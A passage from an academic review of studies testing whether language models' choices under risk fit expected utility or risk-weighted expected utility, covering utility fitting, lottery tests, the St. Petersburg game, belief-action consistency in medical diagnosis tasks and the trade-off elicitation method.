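Some utility function over bundles therefore comes very close to explaining GPT-3.5's purchases. But the CCEI assumes no combination rule, and an EU maximiser and an REU maximiser would both score exactly 1. The purchases in the risk tasks might have distinguished the two, since an REU maximiser can buy equal amounts of both goods at many different prices. Andrews points out, however, that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Although none of the simulated subjects in Dembo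 and colleagues' experiment followed EU, most also came close to it on two-state budgets.

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied GARP to moral opinions. In October 2024 he asked 39 models how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 5, with five statements, including that it is acceptable to withhold the truth if this prevents emotional harm. After an unrestricted round, each model had to pick one complete set of answers from a numbered list, typically of 100, in each of 160 rounds. Seror designed the lists to work like budgets.

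He then compared each model's consistency with that of 1,000 simulated subjects who picked at random from the same lists. No model satisfied GARP exactly, but seven were more consistent than 95% of the random subjects, and two of these were more consistent than 99%. If all 39 models had picked at random, about two would have passed at the 95% level, so the choices of the seven probably have some real structure. The other 32 could have been choosing at random. A Mistral model sometimes added a note that its answer was "just a random selection".

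Seror estimated that the seven consistent models' ideal answers lay between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. A model that always picked the set of answers nearest the midpoint would look consistent on this test even if it had no moral views. None of the options involved chance, so the experiment does not test how a model combines credences with utilities.

### From pairwise choices to utilities

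Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure utilities for a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm selected the most informative ones. In most experiments, they asked the model each question ten times.

To turn the choices into numbers, they used a model of noisy choice named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Each time the language model compares two outcomes, it draws a utility for each and picks the higher one:

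P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a number. If two outcomes have mean utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the language model picks the better one 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues looked for the means and variances that best predicted the observed frequencies.

Several measures improved with a model's size or its score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Larger models gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% for the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

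Some models still picked the same letter when the order of the options was swapped. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference this way when they have to choose. Averaging over the two orders gives each outcome a 50% choice rate, which the fit treats as a tie. The fit would treat a model with no view about the two outcomes the same way.

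### The lottery test

To test for expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the list of outcomes and fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices. They compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' fitted utilities. The two should be equal for an expected-utility maximiser. The average absolute difference between them was smaller for larger models.

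This test depends on the scale of the fitted utilities, which comes from the assumption about noise. For example, Agent B follows REU with r(p) = p², and his utility equals the amount of money. If his choices are noisy, and his chance of picking one option over another depends on the difference between the *square roots* of their values, the Thurstone fit will give a sure $100 a utility of 10 and $0 a utility of 0. B values a coin flip between them at 0.25 × 100 = 25, so the fit gives the coin flip a utility of 5. This is the average of 10 and 0, so B passes the test for expected utility.

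Mazeika and colleagues give this coin flip, for $100 or nothing, as an example of their lotteries. A lottery with two prizes would distinguish B from an EU maximiser. He values a coin flip between $100 and $25 at $43.75, so its fitted utility is 6.6, but the average of the fitted utilities of its prizes is 7.5. Menus containing such lotteries could therefore separate EU from REU if researchers looked at the direction of the gaps. An REU maximiser with r(p) = p² systematically undervalues these lotteries, whereas estimation errors go in both directions. The average size of the gaps combines both effects, and it can shrink just because larger models answer more consistently.

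Mazeika and colleagues ran a related test with 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. In one, the chance of the good ending is 70% from one starting point and 20% from the other. An EU maximiser that values the starting points only for where they lead would place them 70% and 20% of the way up from the bad ending to the good one. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The fit disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic odds, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so it was not automatic. An REU maximiser with r(p) = p² would place the starting points 49% and 4% of the way up, so these scenarios could also have helped to separate the rules.

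Both tests compared choices with expected utility alone. But for payments at different dates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same choices. Hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience declines with delay, fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while exponential discounting, which has a constant rate, fitted them poorly. Researchers could fit EU and REU to choices between lotteries in the same way.

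They also tested lotteries without stated odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility across the possible Democratic winners. The gap between the lottery's utility and this average again tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.68). This seems more impressive than multiplying stated numbers, but the result also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to each winner.

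Direct tests of the axioms have been less favourable to EU. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, although models that reasoned more before answering violated them less. Only violations of the independence axiom help to decide between EU and REU. Violations of transitivity count against both rules.

### Whether one utility function is enough

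Thurstone's model attributes every inconsistency to noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven open-weight models. They had each model compare every pair of 50 items in four sets:

- jokes (which is funnier?)
- people in the path of a runaway car (who should be sacrificed?)
- US cities (which has more people?)
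- isotopes (which has the longer half-life?)

If a model adds the same kind of noise to every item's score, and it usually picks A over B and B over C, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues found that almost every model broke this rule on almost every set by more than chance would explain. The violations remained when they kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

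This does not quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, who allow some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 3, 2 and 0, with standard deviations of 4, 0.6 and 0.8. The model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 98% of the time, but A over C only 77% of the time, which breaks the rule even though the mean utilities give a single ranking. But unequal noise cannot produce a cycle of majority choices, because the model still picks the outcome with the higher mean more than half the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B appears to have produced such a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

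Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several consistent rankings. This could make its choices cyclic, just as a committee can vote in a cycle even if each member's views are consistent. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of rankings to 28 combinations of model and item set. One ranking was enough for 8 of them, and most of the others needed two to five.

It is less clear that these rankings are the different sets of *values* that their account suggests. It took nearly five rankings to account for the answers that OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight model, gave to questions about city populations, which have only one right answer. Different ways of guessing seem to explain those answers better. In simulations, the method was also less reliable at recovering five rankings than four or fewer. But if models do switch between rankings, Lin's result about mixtures is relevant, and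 averages over separate conversations may hide which rule each ranking follows.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with amounts of money. If a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, she should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Models' estimates of what a person would pay were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

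Another objection is that the fitted utilities may have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) first estimated each model's ranking of outcomes. The researchers then gave each model four kinds of task and told it that success would lead to an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without being told which outcome was at stake, and they rated it no higher when that outcome was highly ranked.

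This is compatible with the museum result, since choosing an outcome when asked is different from working harder to bring it about. But it counts against the realist view that the fitted utilities are states that drive a model's behaviour in general. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also found that preferences estimated from choices between actions with uncertain outcomes described models' later actions much better than stated preferences did. Mazeika and colleagues classify their own method as mainly a stated-preference method.

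### Reasoning and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between lotteries and fitted several rules to the answers. All their questions came from three pairs:

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
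| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

The researchers presented each pair of options as gains and as losses, in both orders, and with three instructions about whether to explain the answer. They either stated the odds or showed the model a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. They asked every model each of the resulting 324 questions ten times. They also recruited 360 people to choose from the same pairs.

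The models fell into two clusters. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much as an agent maximising expected payoff would, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had selected pairs on which people tend not to maximise expected payoff.

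Conversational models often changed their answers when the order of the options changed, when gains became losses, or when the instructions asked for an explanation. Asking for a one-sentence explanation generally brought their choices closer to maximising expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often worked less well. Their choices were much further from maximising expected payoff when the prompt showed payoff histories instead of odds. The leading reasoning models gave fairly stable answers under all these changes.

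Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain the split between the two clusters. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, is in the conversational cluster, while the version trained for mathematics is in the reasoning cluster.

The answers to these three questions don't show that the reasoning models are EU maximisers, because all eight possible patterns of answers about gains fit EU. Setting the utility of nothing at 0, an EU maximiser takes option A in the first pair if 100 is worth at least 3.03% more to her than 96, in the second if 5,000 is worth at least 25% more than 3,500, and in the third if 7 is worth at least twice as much as 4. Each pair has its own prizes, so her utilities can meet any combination of these conditions.

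The answers about gains could not rule out REU either, because every option has a single prize. For example, an REU maximiser with utility x² and r(p) = p² ranks such options by their expected payoff.

One more question would have distinguished the two. The first pair is half of a well-known version of the Allais choices, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, but with the prizes divided by 25. At the same scale, the other half offers a choice between 96 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of 100, a 66% chance of 96 and a 1% chance of nothing. The lottery pays 96.36 on average, so an agent who maximises expected payoff takes it. The REU maximiser scores the lottery at 9,118 and the sure 96 at 9,216, so he takes the sure 96. Any EU maximiser who strictly preferred the 33% chance of 100 in the first pair would take the lottery.

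The main rival rule Ge and colleagues fitted was a version of prospect theory. For gains, it uses the same formula as REU, with utility x^σ and a risk function whose shape depends on a parameter γ. They also fitted a regret rule, which did much worse. For GPT-5.1 with stated odds, the regret rule's predictions correlated at 0.61 with the model's choices, compared with 1.00 for prospect theory. They estimated a version that maximises expected payoff with noise, but none that combined a curved utility function with undistorted probabilities, so they did not compare prospect theory with EU in its general form.

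The estimates for GPT-5.1 show how little these menus reveal about the two parts of the rule:

| Version of prospect theory | σ (curve of utility) | γ (shape of risk function) | Correlation with choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate noise for gains and losses | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Single noise level, with loss aversion | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the model values extra money less as the amount grows and gives small probabilities too much weight. In the second row, both patterns are reversed. Yet both sets of parameters predict the same choice from each of the three pairs. The 95% confidence interval for σ in the first version runs from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes the estimate of 0.87. Ge and colleagues warn that the menus may not identify the parameters, and they present the parameters as a description of the choices.

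Kenneth Payne says in the title of a 2025 paper that prospect theory "emerges" in language models, while Wang and colleagues called their paper from the same year *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*. A good fit to prospect theory is weak evidence about the combination rule unless researchers also fit expected utility with a flexible utility function, on menus where the two theories can predict different choices. The 20-token gamble that Mikaelson and colleagues gave newer models has the same limitation.

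### Bids for the St. Petersburg game

*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models, the newest from April 2026, what they would pay to play a gambling game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payoff (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the expected payoff is infinite. Yet people offer only small sums to play, which is known as the St. Petersburg paradox.

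Most of the models also made small bids. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 gave a finite amount, and the median was $10. This rules out maximising expected payoff but few other decision rules. An EU maximiser with utility x^0.78 would value the game at about $10. So would an REU maximiser whose utility equals the amount of money and whose risk function is r(p) = p^1.17.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces the expected payoff from infinity to $21. Both of these agents would lower their bids slightly, to between $9 and $10, but 26 of the 28 models bid the new expected payoff. At least 11 models must therefore have bid $10 or less for the full game and about $21 for the shorter game, which never pays more and sometimes pays less. No agent who respects stochastic dominance would do this, so these bids count against both EU and REU.

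This is probably because the shorter game has an expected payoff that a model can calculate and give as its answer. For the full game, a model may instead repeat the kind of modest sum people usually mention. Other changes produced similar results. When Huang and colleagues told the models they had $10,000 and could play 100 times, 13 of them bid $100 a game, which would use up all the money. When they told the models they had either $100 or $10,000, without mentioning repeated play, 13 bid nearly everything they had. Only five raised their bids moderately with wealth, as people are thought to do.

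The models were also assigned jobs in Washington, such as sorting farm produce, nursing or managing computer systems. Most models' bids either stayed the same or did not rise consistently with income. At temperature 0, adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt increased human-like responses to the changed tasks from 13 to 27 out of 112, but most responses stayed in the same category.

Huang and colleagues took their standard of a human-like response from earlier research and did not run the same tasks on people. They also asked the models for a single number and switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models that offer it, so the models might do better if they could reason first. They did not fit any decision rules, but their comparison of the full and shortened games is informative about EU and REU because it does not depend on a particular utility or risk function.

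### What changes when the subject is a language model

Researchers can put far more questions to a model than to a person. Detecting a squared risk function behind noisy Allais choices takes about a thousand trials, which would exhaust a human subject but are easy to run on a model. Andrews suggests using this capacity to test models on more goods and budgets. Repeating the same questions helps much less. Ge and colleagues found that asking each question 50 times instead of 10 hardly changed their results, and even a million repetitions of their three pairs could not have ruled out expected utility.

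A model also starts each conversation afresh. Lin's example requires seeing which choices go together, so researchers would have to ask about both menus in one conversation, but the first answer may then influence the second.

A choice rate based on ten answers has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Buchanan and Foster avoided this sampling error for some models by reading the probability of each answer directly. This method helps less with reasoning models, because the probability of the final "A" depends on the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Researchers therefore still have to sample many answers from these models.

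Wording affects some results more than others. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long extracts from software projects. The fitted utilities hardly changed. But *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that asking moral questions in several phrasings revealed inconsistencies that a single phrasing would have missed.

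Both findings could be right. A ranking of 500 very different outcomes can stay almost the same even if a model's choices in close comparisons change. But tests of combination rules often rely on close comparisons. In Ge and colleagues' first pair, the expected payoffs differ by about 1%, so a small effect of wording could reverse the choice.

The role a model plays can matter even more. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Andrews reports that in a 2025 study by Wen, giving a model a specialist role such as "economist" made it substantially less likely to satisfy GARP. An experiment therefore measures a model's choices in a particular role, and the results may differ in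 another.

Finally, the problem may have appeared in a model's training data. Textbooks describe both what most people choose in the Allais problem and why an EU maximiser would choose differently. A model could reproduce either answer from memory, regardless of how it would choose between unfamiliar lotteries. Ge and colleagues changed the prizes in classic problems to reduce this risk, but their first pair keeps the original probabilities of 33% and 34%, which a model might still recognise. Changing the structure of a problem, as Huang and colleagues did, is a stronger check.

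Budgets with randomly drawn prices are less exposed to this problem because a model can't have memorised a published answer. Even so, it may recognise an exercise about risk and calculate expected payoffs because that is the textbook method. Its choices would then fit EU on every menu, but they might not predict how it would choose when a decision under risk did not look like an exercise.

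## Studies that measure beliefs as well as choices

Three other people make the same choices about the party as the host, but they would give different answers if we asked them for the chance of a storm. The host would say 20%. The woman who expects a storm but cares mostly about sunny days would say 50%, the neighbour who thinks a storm almost impossible would say 1%, and the woman whose risk function squares her inflated credences would say 45%.

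Measuring credences separately therefore leaves the others fewer ways to imitate the host. Someone who sincerely puts the chance of a storm at 50% and still chooses as the host does must either value the outcomes differently or combine them differently. We would also have to measure her utilities to find out which.

Measuring credences as well as choices may not be enough to distinguish decision rules. Agent A maximises expected utility (EU) with square-root utility, and Agent B maximises risk-weighted expected utility (REU) with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money. Both believe the stated odds, yet they rank all single-prize lotteries in the same order.

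### Separating weights from utilities

In a working paper on options that unfold over time, such as streams of income, Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *Local Expected Utility on Hilbert Spaces*, states what choices identify with and without a separate measurement. The model scores an option by multiplying each of its payoffs a by a decision weight p and a utility coefficient u, and adding the results:

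V = p₁·u₁·a₁ + p₂·u₂·a₂ + …

Choices reveal only the products θ = p·u, which is why the woman who expects a storm can choose as the host does. But if someone has measured the utilities independently, and none of them is zero, the weights follow:

pⱼ = (θⱼ/uⱼ) / (θ₁/u₁ + θ₂/u₂ + …)

Suppose someone's choices show that an extra token counts for 0.5 in sun, 0.3 in drizzle and 0.2 in a storm. If a token is worth the same to her in all weathers, these numbers are her decision weights. But if a separate measurement finds that a token is worth 2.5 to her in sun, 1 in drizzle and 0.4 in a storm, dividing by these values gives decision weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so she expects a storm.

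The result assumes that the score is linear in the payoffs, that the options vary enough to reveal every product, and that we know the form of the noise in the choices. It also needs a measure of utility that does not assume a combination rule, or the argument would be circular.

A decision weight can also differ from a credence, although the two are equal for an EU maximiser. For the REU host with r(p) = p², the garden's weights are 0.25 for sun, 0.24 for a storm and 0.51 for drizzle, because drizzle has the worst outcome. If the storm had the best outcome, its weight would fall from 0.24 to 0.04, although she would think it just as likely. Charles-Cadogan therefore treats EU and rank-dependent rules as further restrictions on the recovered weights, and an observer can test these restrictions separately.

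### The trade-off method

Utilities inferred from certainty equivalents will be wrong if the observer assumes the wrong decision rule. A and B are both indifferent between a certain 100 and a 50% chance of 400. An observer who assumes EU will conclude that 100 has half the utility of 400 for both of them, but for B it has only a quarter.

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, avoid this error by comparing lotteries with each other. Suppose one coin flip pays x₁ on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays 100 on heads and 25 on tails. We raise or lower x₁ until the agent is indifferent:

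A: ½ × √x₁ = ½ × 10 + ½ × 5, so √x₁ = 15 and x₁ = 225

B: ¼ × x₁ = ¼ × 100 + ¾ × 25, so x₁ = 175

We then put the agent's own answer in place of the 100 and ask again. A is now indifferent between x₂ or nothing and 225 or 25, and B between x₂ or nothing and 175 or 25:

A: √x₂ = 15 + 5 = 20, so x₂ = 400

B: ¼ × x₂ = ¼ × 175 + ¾ × 25, so x₂ = 250

Each agent's three amounts are equally spaced in utility. A's amounts of 100, 225 and 400 have utilities of 10, 15 and 20. B's utility equals money, so its amounts of 100, 175 and 250 are 75 apart.

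To see why this works under both rules, let w be the weight that the agent gives to heads. The first indifference implies

w × (u(x₁) − u(100)) = (1 − w) × (u(25) − u(0))

The second implies the same equation with u(x₂) − u(x₁) in the first bracket. The right side is the same, so the two steps in utility must be equal, whatever w is. The observer does not need to know that w is ½ for A and ¼ for B.

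The weight cancels only if heads has the better outcome in every lottery. Suppose we had started from 0 instead of 100. The first question would compare x₁ or nothing with 0 on heads and 25 on tails, and both agents would answer 25. The second would compare x₂ or nothing with a sure 25, and both would answer 100. The observer would wrongly infer that B has a square-root utility function, because these questions use only sure amounts and single prizes.

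Once we know the agent's utilities, we can measure a point on her risk function with one more question. We offer her either the middle amount for certain or a gamble that gives the highest amount with probability p and the lowest otherwise, and we vary p until she is indifferent. The middle amount's utility is halfway between the other two, so r(p) = ½ at that point. Every EU maximiser is indifferent at p = 50%, however curved her utility function is. A is indifferent between a sure 225 and a 50% chance of 400 (otherwise 100), while B is indifferent between a sure 175 and a 71% chance of 250 (otherwise 100). We can measure more points on the risk function by using a longer sequence of amounts.

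The method also works when nobody knows the odds. Wakker and Deneffe suggest using an event such as the success of an operation, or just the word "probably", as long as the subject gives it the same weight in each question. They tried the method on 54 students and medical residents who imagined choosing between operations, and in a second experiment about money. People were more averse to risk with years of life than with money, but the curvature of their utility functions was similar. They concluded that the extra aversion came from larger departures from EU, which a single certainty equivalent could not have shown.

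The method takes more questions, and because each answer goes into the next question, an early mistake affects all the later ones. The form of the question can also produce what looks like a risk function. The model in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) predicts that people who compare a lottery with a list of sure payments will seem to overweight small probabilities, and that the pattern reverses if the list is of chances instead. B's answer of 71% would therefore be more convincing if direct choices between lotteries gave the same risk function.

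The method also cannot separate EU from the affine and multiplicative rules. Asking for a credence does not help, because a question that asks for a number from 0 to 1 sets the scale, and an agent whose credences run from 1 to 10 can convert her answer to fit it.

### Could a rational agent say this and do that?

Few experimenters give language models a long series of trade-off questions. It is easier to ask for a probability and a decision and check whether the two are consistent. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, did this with four medical tasks: diagnosing structural heart disease, diagnosing diabetes, and finding the causes of fever and of crying in children. They described a patient and asked for the probability of the condition. In a separate conversation, they described the same patient and asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule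 it out or defer. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 200 patients per task, asking about each patient five times.

They then asked whether any near-rational agent could hold the stated probability as its credence and act as the model did. Such an agent can have any utility function and several kinds of noise, including softmax, but its utility may depend only on the action and on whether the patient has the condition. If utility could also depend on the patient's other details, it could explain any behaviour, whatever the agent's credences.

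Such an agent must meet two conditions. First, its credence must contain everything it knows about the diagnosis that affects its action. A model fails this condition if, among the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of heart disease, those it diagnoses have the disease more often than those it clears. Its actions then reflect information that its stated probability leaves out. Second, a higher credence must make the agent more inclined towards actions that are better when the patient has the disease. This second condition is needed because an agent that states random probabilities and acts at random would meet the first.

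All 16 combinations of model and task violated the first condition, though often only slightly. The researchers measured how much better they could predict a model's action if they knew the true diagnosis as well as the stated probability. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the improvement ranged from 0.2% on diabetes to 11.5% on crying. The largest improvement for any combination was 22.8%, for DeepSeek R1 on fever.

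In 12 of the 16 combinations, the true diagnosis improved the prediction even when the patient's details were already included. This is odd because the models saw only those details, not the diagnosis. The most likely explanation is that the prediction algorithm failed to capture some of the ways the details influenced the models.

The models violated the second condition less often. In comparisons between making a diagnosis and ruling it out, only Llama on diabetes showed significant violations. Comparisons with deferral produced more, but GPT-5 with high reasoning had none.

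They also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent. A model's probability of illness should equal the average of its probabilities of illness given each possible value of some further detail, weighted by how likely it thinks each value is. Models deviated from this average much more than a simple statistical baseline did, and the models whose probabilities best fitted their actions were not reliably more consistent.

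These tests cannot favour EU over REU, because both conditions also hold for an REU maximiser. Her action depends on the patient only through her credence, and she becomes more inclined to diagnose as that credence rises. Yamin and colleagues note that the first condition also holds for agents who distort probabilities as prospect theory describes. A failure is therefore evidence that the stated probability does not accurately report the model's credence, or that the model follows neither family of rules.

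### Recovering the costs of mistakes

Four of the same researchers, Yamin, Tang, Horvitz and Wilder, later estimated utilities in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They used the same models and kinds of task, and treated the stated probability as the model's credence. They then estimated the losses from a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained the model's decisions, assuming that it minimised expected loss with softmax noise. Choices identify only the ratios between these losses, because doubling all the losses and the noise leaves the probability of each choice unchanged.

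They also asked each model which costs it was using. The table shows how often its decision was the best one according to its stated probability and each set of costs:

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt included the model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
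| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities were inaccurate, and often exaggerated how much worse they treated a false negative than a false positive. But the comparison favored the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to explain the same decisions they were then compared with. In some tasks, models deferred on nearly every patient, which a very low deferral cost explains regardless of the probabilities the models state.

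When the models were told which costs to use, their fitted costs usually moved towards the instructed ones, but often stopped short or went too far. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

Giving a model the correct probability should change its credence but not its costs. If only the credence had changed, the researchers could have predicted the benefit by replacing the stated probability with the correct one. The correlation between this prediction and the actual benefit was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they also replaced the old costs with costs fitted to the new decisions. Models given a probability in the prompt acted as if the cost of deferring had risen. An experimenter who supplies the odds to fix a model's credences may therefore also change its apparent utilities.

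GPT-5's score of 100% shows that its decisions depended on the probability in a regular way, but they could still have come from another rule. Suppose a correct diagnosis has a utility of 0 and either kind of error has a utility of −1. An EU maximiser who assigns deferring a utility of −0.2 will defer whenever the probability of illness is between 20% and 80%. So will an REU maximiser with r(p) = p² who assigns deferring a utility of −0.36. At 80%, the REU maximiser values a diagnosis of illness at −1 + 0.8² = −0.36, the same as deferring, and the same calculation applies to a diagnosis of no illness at 20%. If neither may defer, both switch from one diagnosis to the other at 50%.

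Even if we know the agent's credences, we cannot tell these two apart, because we don't know its costs. Stating the costs in the prompt would separate them if we could be sure that the agent adopted them. An REU maximiser that adopts a stated deferral cost of 0.2 defers when its credence is between about 11% and 89%. But a researcher who assumes EU will infer a deferral cost of 0.11 and conclude that the agent only partly followed the instruction.

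Measuring the costs in a separate task would help only if they carried over. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices but did not predict how well the models performed.

### Is the stated probability the one that drives the choice?

The fitted costs are also accurate only if the model acts on the probability it states. If it acts on odds of illness twice as high as the odds it states, the fitted cost of a false negative will be twice the cost the model actually assigns. In tests of sensitivity to random errors, shifting the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the median cost ratios in the main condition by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports changed them by less than 2%. These tests would not detect a systematic gap between the probabilities a model states and those it acts on.

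*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats the probability a model states as one imperfect measurement of its belief among several. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For each case, they inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

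For the most capable models, this one number explained 60% to 90% of the variation in held-out answers. Stated probabilities were among the better measures of it. Weaker models were much less predictable. Sometimes their decisions seemed to depend on the same number, but with thresholds that did not match their instructions.

Some of the questions could also help to separate EU from REU. Smolin and Wilder gave the same decision problem in three forms that are equivalent for an EU maximiser who values only the stated payoffs. An REU maximiser with r(p) = p² would treat them differently:

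| Instruction | EU maximiser acts above | REU maximiser acts above |
|---|---|---|
| Act if the probability is above one third | 33% | 33% |
| A false negative is twice as bad as a false positive | 33% | 27% |
| Acting is a bet that wins 2 or loses 1 | 33% | 58% |

For the most capable language models, Smolin and Wilder could predict answers to one form from a model fitted to the other two, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. This is some evidence against a risk function as strong as r(p) = p², which would have put the betting threshold far from the others. A milder risk function could have gone unnoticed. Their method also assumes that a language model's stated probabilities match its credences on average, so it cannot show whether the model systematically overstates or understates them.

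A stated confidence may not be a pure credence either. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had four models answer questions, report their confidence, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Confidence predicted this decision substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. This makes stated confidence useful for measuring what guides a model's actions. But if "80% confident" partly means "ready to answer", the report already reflects how the model weighs a wrong answer against abstaining. Its choices will then look coherent with its beliefs because the reported belief partly describes the choice.

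Another difficulty is that a model's preference can change as it reasons. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents choosing among four moves changed their preferred move six times on average before settling on one. A probability from a separate conversation may therefore come from different reasoning than the choice did. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while and then questioned separate copies of the conversation. An evaluator could do the same, asking one copy for a probability and another for a decision, so that neither answer influences the other.

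### Telling a different rule from a misreported belief

Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of illness at 30% when asked, but its choices do not maximize expected utility at that probability. It might be following another decision rule, acting on a different probability, or giving noisy answers.

Noise is the easiest explanation to check. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a question, the stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Variation of this size could by itself violate their first condition. If a model's reported probability is 30% both when its credence is 20% and when it is 40%, its actions will carry information that its reports lack. If noise causes this mismatch between actions and reports, averaging many reports for the same patient should shrink it, but it should remain under the other two explanations.

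We can tell those two apart by offering the model a choice between a prize if the patient is ill and the same prize with a stated probability, then varying that probability until the model is indifferent. Under both EU and REU, this matching probability equals the credence the model acts on. Utility and risk attitude cancel because both options have the same prize and the same risk function applies to both.

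We can then measure how much weight illness gets in two kinds of bet, using utilities from the trade-off method. One kind pays more if the patient is ill, and the other pays less:

| Explanation | Matching probability | Weight on illness when it pays more | Weight on illness when it pays less |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, acting on a credence of 0.2 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| REU with r(p) = p², acting on a credence of 0.3 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.51 |

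A misreported credence gives illness the same wrong weight in both bets, whereas a risk function makes the weight depend on whether illness is the good or the bad outcome. If both are present, the matching probability will differ from the stated 30%, and the weight on illness will differ between the two bets.

This procedure assumes that the model values the prize equally whether or not the patient is ill, so tokens would be a better prize than anything connected with the patient. It also assumes that the model treats the unknown odds of the patient being ill the same way as stated odds. People often treat the two differently, and *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues) extended the trade-off method to test whether people's utility functions also differ between the two cases. One check is to also find the matching probability for the patient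 being healthy. If the two matching probabilities are 20% and 80%, both could be credences. If they are 20% and 70%, the model may be avoiding bets with unstated odds, and neither number can be taken as its credence.

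## Evidence from inside the model

With measured credences, measured utilities and enough choices, an observer could work out which function from beliefs and values to choices a model fits, but she would still not know which procedure the model uses to compute it. The party host, for example, could get the garden's expected utility of 6.6 by multiplying each utility by its credence and adding the results. She could also imagine a large number of days, with the weather drawn at random according to her credences, and average how good the parties are. She would then never multiply a credence by a utility, but her choices would still fit expected utility (EU).

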